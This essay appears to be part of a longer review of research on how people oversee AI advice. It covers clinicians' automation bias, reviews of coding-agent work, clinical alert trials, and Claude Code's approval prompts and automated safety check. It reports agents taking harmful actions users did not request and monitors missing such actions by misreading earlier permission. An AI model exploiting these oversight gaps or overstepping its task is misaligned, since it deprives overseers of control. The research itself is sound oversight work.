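*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination lost accuracy in decision-making tasks and did significantly better in content-creation tasks. It tended to beat both the person and the AI when people were the more accurate of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

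Later trials with doctors used large language models, which that analysis barely covered. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on using such models for second opinions in medicine, reviews several of these trials. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a second trial by Goh's group, on managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In a 2026 trial, Everett and colleagues tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Doctors diagnosed better with either arrangement than with conventional resources. Neither the management trial nor the 2026 trial showed that doctors with AI were reliably better than the AI alone.

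A meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also reports, found that clinicians with a language model outperform those without one on several diagnostic measures. The benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case, and there was a substantial risk that journals had published mainly favourable results. The evidence that AI helps doctors is therefore stronger than it was in 2024, but the evidence that doctors improve on the AI is still weak.

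### Gains where the AI is right, losses where it is wrong

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) reported enough detail in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to separate the effect of an AI's right answers from that of its wrong ones. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. Each physician first answered alone, then saw the answer and cited sources from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering. The physicians could then change their answers.

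The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven of the 46 improved and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The physicians' accuracy when CORA was wrong can also be calculated from the published counts. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of those 92 (52%) before they saw its answer and in 31 (34%) afterwards. In the 644 decisions where CORA was right, their accuracy rose from 73% to 90%. CORA alone would have scored 87.5% overall, about five points higher than the physicians scored with its help.

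Shi and colleagues found a similar split on a much larger scale, in tasks that resemble AI oversight, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive, and answering factual questions. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from 416 people recruited online. They took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer to each item, so their figures describe groups of three rather than individuals.

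Some raters worked alone, and others had one of two kinds of help:

- With "Top-N" assistance, the rater saw the model's three best candidate answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, and the interface did not show the model's confidence.
- With "iterative subtask delegation", the model divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the ones it was confident about. The rater could edit those answers and had to supply the rest.

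The first kind of help used a Claude Sonnet model and the second a Gemini model. The table compares both with the physicians' results.

| Assistance | Accuracy overall | Where the AI was wrong | Where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% → 82.6% | 52% → 34% | 73% → 90% |
| Top-N (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtask delegation (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

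The overall figures for Top-N hardly moved because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. The committees gained 7.3 points on the items Sonnet got right (about 65%) and lost 16.1 points on those it got wrong (about 35%). Weighted by these shares, the gain was 4.8 points and the loss was 5.6.

Part of the loss came from how raters used the alternatives. When the model's first choice was wrong but its second or third was right, raters who picked one of the three candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% of the time on a set about values. These are the cases where showing three candidates should help. Subtask delegation was meant to leave the difficult parts to the person, but on a set of questions about culture the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of producing their own.

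The effects also varied widely by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. Top-N lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions, where the assistant could not search the web but the benchmarked model could. Committees without help correctly judged 89.7% of unsafe detailed plans, compared with 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with subtask delegation. Accuracy on safe plans rose with help, so the help made raters more likely to approve plans, whether safe or unsafe.

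Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons between conditions do not identify causal effects. They ran the conditions as separate online studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so participants may have differed between conditions. They also classified the AI as right or wrong on each item using the model's standalone answer, which was not always the advice that a rater saw.

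Small faults in data handling could also change the result. On the culture questions, the software at first discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings but only 0.08% of those made with subtask delegation, because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtask delegation on that dataset until the researchers corrected it. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, every physician answered each question both before and after the advice, which avoids the problem of comparing different groups.

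### When assistance is worth having

The formula for team accuracy shows how often an AI must be right for its help to raise average accuracy. Physicians' accuracy rose by about 16 points where CORA was right and fell by about 18 where it was wrong. If those figures stayed the same, assistance would raise their average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time, and CORA was right 87.5% of the time. The threshold is about 69% for Top-N, whose model was right 65% of the time, and about 56% for subtask delegation, whose model was right 63% of the time. The physicians benefited more mainly because their AI made fewer errors.

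The calculation assumes that people would treat each answer the same way if the AI's accuracy changed, but according to the complacency theory, they would not.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked both with and without a very accurate AI system. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Working with the AI improved accuracy more often than it reduced it. Accuracy fell in 32 observations, and 12 of these met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's mistake.

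The denominator matters here too, because those 12 cases are 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the observations where the AI was wrong.

### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

An AI tends to make mistakes on cases that people would also find hard. To separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the case, researchers can give people wrong advice on purpose.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises one of the strongest such tests of a language model, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious patient cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers made sure ChatGPT's suggestions were error-free for one group and inserted clinically significant errors for the other. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted it. The group with flawed suggestions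 scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The trial assigned the advice at random, so the advice probably caused the difference between the groups. But the comparison group received error-free AI advice, so the difference combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The trial therefore cannot show how the misled physicians would have done without AI. It does show that AI errors can still mislead physicians who have taken a substantial course on AI.

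An earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also recounts, tested a different kind of error. They gave clinicians recommendations from a systematically biased AI that repeatedly made the same type of mistake. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning, which should have helped them notice the pattern, did not remove the effect.

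### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know the right answer can still reject a wrong one by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI changes this decision. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform or the vehicle a character drives. They could always leave a question unanswered or write that they did not know.

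The researchers chose the questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to an unreliable answer, not how often AI misleads people in ordinary use.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult the model. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it. In the next three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it.

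| Experiment | Declined: without AI | Declined: with AI | Correct: without AI | Correct: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, advice shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, advice shown automatically, payment with reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

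People with AI were also more confident. In the second experiment without payment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 among those who worked alone and 75.9 among those who could ask the model. Fewer answers were correct with AI than without it, so the advice must have led some people to give up answers they knew or could have worked out.

The payments are relevant to the earlier question of whether higher stakes make people check more. People who stood to lose money asked for advice less often (4.93 times out of six in the second experiment, compared with 5.44 for the others) and gave more correct answers, as the cost-benefit account predicts. But the effect was small. With these payments, it makes sense to answer only when more than 50% sure, yet people with AI still answered nearly every question, and most of their answers were wrong. The researchers had expected payment to have less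 effect on declining to answer when AI was available, but the data did not support this. The result is only weak evidence about vigilance, because a six-question task is too short to tire anyone.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, because the model was unreliable. That follows only if participants could tell it was unreliable. Nobody told them how accurate the model was, and someone who had found chatbots usually right might reasonably have expected the same here. The researchers' checks give that expectation some support, since GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. On this reading, the participants reasoned acceptably but started from too high an estimate of the model's accuracy.

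The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the advice is usually right. IBM Think reported that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

### Checking a coding agent's work

Participants in the film experiments had little way to test an answer during the task, whereas programmers can run the code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, therefore used programming tasks to study what people do between receiving an AI's work and accepting it. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks. In each one, an AI agent wrote a function directly into the file, and the person had to get it through a set of automatic checks before submitting it. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

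Each person saw three kinds of result, twice each: correct code, code with a silent defect, and code with a visible failure. Code with a silent defect broke a less obvious requirement but passed the automatic checks. Code with a visible failure failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem.

The researchers recorded usable outcomes for 71 silent defects and traced how far each person's checking got.

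| Stage | Cases | Share of the 71 |
|---|---|---|
| The person did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 | 92% |
| The checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| The checking produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 49% |
| The person recognised the defect | 30 | 42% |
| The person repaired it | 26 | 37% |

People repaired two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. In six of the 43 failures, the person relied on the automatic checks alone. In 23, the person made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, the person tested for a plausible but unrelated risk. In another five, the person misread evidence that exposed the defect, and in the remaining four, the person recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

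One task shows why generic checks fail. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge would necessarily expose this error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero.

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so neither laziness nor blind trust alone explains these results. But much of that checking was the kind that took the least effort and found the fewest defects. People were usually confident even when they had missed a defect, rating their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such cases. Time was a better guide than confidence. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Successful checking also involved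 longer periods without typing, which could mean that people were reading or thinking. A log of clicks and keystrokes would therefore be a poor measure of how carefully someone had checked.

People easily spotted the faulty code when the failure was visible. The experiment's design makes this contrast larger than it might be at work, because the comment pointed to the problem and nobody could submit code that failed the checks. The contrast still shows that most people were willing to act on an error but lacked a sign that there was one.

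A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. People repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because only six people contributed to the second group.

Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part.

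### Anchoring and time pressure in pathology

In the experiments described so far, an answer was mostly either right or wrong. Many professional judgements are estimates, where bad advice can pull a person part of the way towards an error. This pull is called anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a number one has been shown. Researchers often measure it with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

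If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. A weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. People typically give other people's advice a weight of only about 0.3.

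Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied both anchoring and automation bias in this kind of task. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. In each round, they had limited time for half of the patches.

The experts did better overall with the AI. Time pressure had worsened their unaided estimates, and the AI's help reduced that effect. The researchers also found an automation bias rate of about 7%, counting cases in which an expert replaced a correct estimate with an incorrect one after wrong advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's first estimate.

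Time pressure made the errors from automation bias larger and gave the AI's number more influence, but it did not make the bias more frequent. This fits the divided-attention account of over-reliance better than the idea that people either check or do not check. A hurried expert may still look at the image but adjust the AI's number less. Experts depended less on the AI if they were more experienced or were confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt confident while using the AI depended on it more.

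All the experts did the unaided round first, so the design cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of practice. Even without advice, an expert may also give different estimates for the same image two weeks apart, so some of the reversals that Rosbach and colleagues counted as automation bias could be ordinary variation. A third round without AI, or a control group that did both rounds without it, would have shown how many.

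### How length, confidence and sources affect trust

An expert who cannot check an answer directly may judge it by how it is presented. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's did. Both problems became smaller when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how sure the model was. Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

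In Lee and See's terms, longer answers harm calibration because they raise trust without changing what the system can do. But in the experiment described in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists were most accurate when GPT-4's advice included a step-by-step rationale. The other radiologists received either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation or a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. The two findings are compatible if detailed reasoning gives experts something specific to check, while lay readers take it as a sign of competence, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

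Cited sources can inform people or mislead them. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians in their study to judge whether CORA's sources supported its answer, separately from whether they thought the answer was right. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most physicians saw support, and 65.8% of the time when most did not. On average, it was therefore sensible to treat supporting sources as a reason to believe the answer.

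Physicians were more likely to give up a right answer when at least one source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. They kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 cases without apparent support. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician adopted the right answer 76.9% of the time with apparent support and 34% of the time without it. The figures for CORA's wrong answers come from only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not vary the sources at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

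### What these designs can measure

The experiments differ greatly in how often the AI was wrong and in who decided where its errors fell.

| Experiment | Participants | Origin of the errors | Share of the AI's work that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 3,132 people recruited online | Questions chosen because the model failed them | Nearly all |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | Planted by the researchers | Two-thirds, half of it silently |
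| Shi and colleagues | 416 people recruited online | The models' own, on tasks chosen to be hard for them | About 35% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | The model's own | 12.5% |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Pathologists | The model's own | 2.3% |

By planting errors, researchers get enough errors to study and can change one factor at a time. With a silent defect in every third task, 36 people were enough to show where checking fails. At an error rate of 1%, the same people would have encountered about two silent defects in total. But if rare errors are harder to catch, as theories of vigilance and complacency predict, people may catch a larger share of errors in an experiment where errors are frequent than they would at work.

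Being in an experiment can also make people suspicious. After the first three coding tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had worked. One participant, who had unexpectedly failed a task, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. The share of silent defects that people repaired rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they chose their checks better and understood them better. Doctors who approve a wrong draft seldom get such prompt and complete feedback.

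Other features of experiments can have the opposite effect, leading people to miss errors they would catch at work. Some participants in the coding study felt that little was at stake and said they would have checked important work more carefully. A wrong answer about a film cost at most 10 cents. People recruited online might catch more errors if they knew the patient's history, had a colleague to ask or had a licence to lose. The experiments alone don't show which of these influences is larger. An hour-long experiment also cannot show what happens after months with the same system.

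The frequency of harm at work depends on three quantities, which a simple product brings together:

share of cases where AI makes a right answer wrong = AI's error rate × chance that the person would have been right alone × chance that the person then follows the AI

For the physicians with CORA, this is 12.5% × 52% × 35%, or about 2.3% of decisions. If the drafting system in the earlier example erred in 5% of cases and the doctor behaved like these physicians, the result would be about 0.9%, or nine drafts in 1,000. The practice can measure its system's error rate by auditing its own drafts, but it cannot safely reuse the physicians' figures for the other two quantities. Even within the coding experiment, the share of silent defects that people repaired ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

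## Trials of alerts, approval prompts and forced checks

Several groups have tested whether people catch more errors when software alerts them to a problem, asks for their approval or makes them think before they accept an answer. In working clinics in Kenya, alerts reduced the number of errors that doctors later found in patients' records. When a coding agent asked people to approve its commands, they approved most of the dangerous ones that had been planted. Every remedy also takes up users' time or tries their patience.

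### Alerts to clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of AI Consult at these clinics. The tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and raises an alert when it finds a probable mistake. It comments after the clinician has made a decision, so the alerts concern the clinician's errors.

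The tool runs each time a clinician finishes typing in one of five fields of the electronic record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines) and moves on. A language model, GPT-4o, assesses the entry with the help of local guidelines and worked examples, and returns one of three colours:

- Green means no concern and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
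- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

After a red alert, the clinician can still leave the decision as it was.

The main difficulty was deciding what should trigger a red alert. Early versions raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed that threshold and kept red alerts for missing vital signs. Penda at first ran the model only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of notes the clinician was still writing, which led to a run of pointless pop-ups. The green tick was also useful, because without it clinicians waited in case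 an alert was coming.

The first version of Penda's AI Consult commented only when clinicians asked, and they used it in about 60% of visits. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when that version was in use. The tool made actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and more than half of those recommendations (67) appeared in the final record. In 118 encounters, a risk in the clinician's first notes was completely gone from the final version. Clinicians also ignored much good advice, leaving their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters.

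Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the same version had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance that a random sample of 100 would contain no harmful responses is less than 1 in 1,000. The two sets of reviewers probably judged harm by different standards.

### Error rates with and without AI Consult

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It ran the tool silently for the other half, to record the alerts they would have seen. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

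The table gives results for the main period, which began on 1 March. The two columns of error rates are calculated from the relative reductions and the numbers of visits per error avoided, both reported by Korom and colleagues.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 11.3 |
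| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 13.9 |

The tool prevented many errors, but physicians who reviewed the visits still found a treatment error in about half of those where clinicians had the tool. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so the absolute error rates are less certain than the difference between the groups.

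The colours helped to separate good treatment decisions from bad ones. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green, so a clinician could not safely take green as approval. For tests, the error rate differed little between colours (29%, 33% and 31%).

The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At 3.4 extra minutes per visit, clinicians spent roughly 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, although the tool also prevented other errors in that time. All the clinicians who answered a survey about the tool said it improved the quality of their care, but only 63% of those with access responded. Some complained of alert fatigue and of advice that kept changing during a visit.

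### What changed with coaching

At first, clinicians with the tool ended 35–40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and began coaching clinicians in March. Respected colleagues at each clinic showed others how they used the tool. Managers told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers, and praised those who did well.

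The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% to 16%. Despite the coaching, the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved were getting worse again by the end.

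Coaching may explain only part of the improvement. During the first month, Penda also adjusted the thresholds and cut the average response time to under three seconds, and by March everyone had more practice. No group used the improved tool without coaching, and the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap.

Clinicians with the tool also made fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in their group and stayed at 45–50% in the other. Their skills seem to have improved rather than declined, at least over eleven weeks, but they could also have learned to write notes that satisfied the tool. Their notes did become longer, and because the physicians judged only the written record, fuller notes could have looked like better care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

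### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

Patients' health is a harder test than the quality of their records. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of nearly the same tool at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed patients for 14 days.

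Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The two groups had very different mixes of clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool helped patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimated a plausible effect of between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

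Expert reviewers again preferred the records that clinicians wrote with the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both about 70% higher. This time the tool added almost no time to consultations, which had a median length of 11 minutes in both groups. The model cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

The researchers also examined 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinicians' responses were unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Clinicians often failed to act fully on these alerts even though they were mostly right, unlike the false alerts that can teach people to ignore an alarm.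 Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

Several factors may explain why better records did not measurably improve health. Clinicians acted on only part of the advice, and only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure that better care could have prevented. Some errors that reviewers mark may have no effect within 14 days. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended in the same network, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool. Hospital admission and death are the most direct outcomes, but they are so rare in primary care that the researchers estimated a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

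### Approval prompts for a coding agent

AI Consult interrupts only when it finds a serious problem, whereas an approval prompt can appear before every action of a certain kind, even if the action is safe. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has traditionally asked users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people use these prompts.

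Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated check of the same commands blocked 937, or 89%, and did equally well at any point in a session. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

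| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only about 5% of those that the check missed, so they added little as second reviewers.

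In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts a larger piece of work. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and concern the user's own goal, so users may pay more attention to them. Users can also reject a harmless plan because they want something different, so the difference between the two rates does not measure how well they spot errors.

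Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which control the computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users annoyed by constant prompts can therefore end up with no protection, even for actions they would have wanted to see.

### How much the approval study proves

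Anthropic tested its own product and published the results when it made the automated check the default for most individual and team plans. It chose the dangerous commands and decided what counted as clearly dangerous. The published results for the testers include only the share of dangerous commands that they and the check stopped, not how often either stopped a harmless one, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

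The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose. Developers might check more carefully when a command could delete a week of their work, or less carefully when they are in a hurry and have approved the agent's commands for months without trouble. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between people who saw it at different points in a session. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. The decline fits the theories of vigilance and approval fatigue, but the study does not show how quickly any one person's attention declined.

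Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, a language model graded the harm, and users chose which mode to use. Those who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

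### An automated check in place of the prompt

The automated check is another AI model that reviews riskier actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. An earlier engineering report, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tested the check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far while working for the company's staff. The check missed 17% of these and also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

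The 17% miss rate represents nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check missed a similar share, 11%, in the study with testers, although the planted commands were meant to be obvious. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

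Blocking a larger share of dangerous actions would also block more ordinary ones. When Anthropic tested a stricter first stage of the check alone, that stage missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

If one action in 1,000 went too far, even a 0.4% false-positive rate would make most blocks false alarms. Among 100,000 actions, the check would correctly block 83 and wrongly block about 400, so only about 17% of its blocks would be justified. If each block sent an alert to a person, that person might soon stop reading the alerts. In this design, the agent usually receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue, so most false alarms use computing time rather than the user's attention. The software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

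Anthropic says the check is much better than no approvals but arguably worse than careful review of every action, and does not recommend replacing such review with it where the stakes are high. The study with testers suggests that careful review is uncommon, at least under those conditions, so the practical question is whether an organisation can get people to carefully review the few actions that matter most.

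Automated checkers can also over-rely on other tools. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a necessary safeguard was present. These false assurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. Telling the models to treat the notes with caution did not reliably help. When the notes were false, checking each one in a separate step raised accuracy by 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.

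### Deciding before seeing the advice

Interfaces can also use what researchers call cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an answer. In the most familiar one, the person commits to a decision before seeing the AI's advice, so they have at least considered the case and can notice if the advice differs from their own decision.

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing in 2021. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, designs that withheld information or asked users to decide first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. However, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

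Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and none of three forcing designs reduced the influence of biased AI advice. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forced checks may have made automation bias worse. In the dermatology experiment with CORA, physicians made a decision before seeing the advice but gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so deciding first may still have prevented some errors.

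Requiring people to decide before they see the AI's answer suits a diagnosis better than a long piece of work. A programmer who had to write the code before seeing the agent's version would gain little from the agent. Ghosh and colleagues therefore tested mandatory questions about an AI's plan. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which the AI produced a plan and a draft. Three groups had to answer short questions about the plan before they reviewed the draft. The first identified the assumptions behind the plan, the second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and the third did both. A fourth group had no questions.

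Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both these and "what if" questions was no better and may have been worse. In separate interviews and trials with 12 people, participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, although these worked less well in the main experiment. A company that chose between such designs by asking its users could easily pick the less effective one.

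Forced checks take the most time when they apply to every output. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example had to spend one minute recording her own decision before seeing each draft. For 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, this would take 1,000 minutes. If she loses 60 minutes to each missed error, the rule would have to prevent about 17 more errors, a third of the total, to save time overall. If the rule applied only to the 135 drafts that trigger an alert, it would take 135 minutes and would have to prevent only two or three of the 40 errors among them.

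### Stated uncertainty and warnings on every output

A language model's answers can also include expressions of doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. They appear to have accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

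A statement of doubt takes little time to read, but it helps readers choose what to check only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The later experiment by Steyvers and colleagues supports using such statements, since people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. If the model is confident but wrong, wording that matches its confidence falsely reassures the reader.

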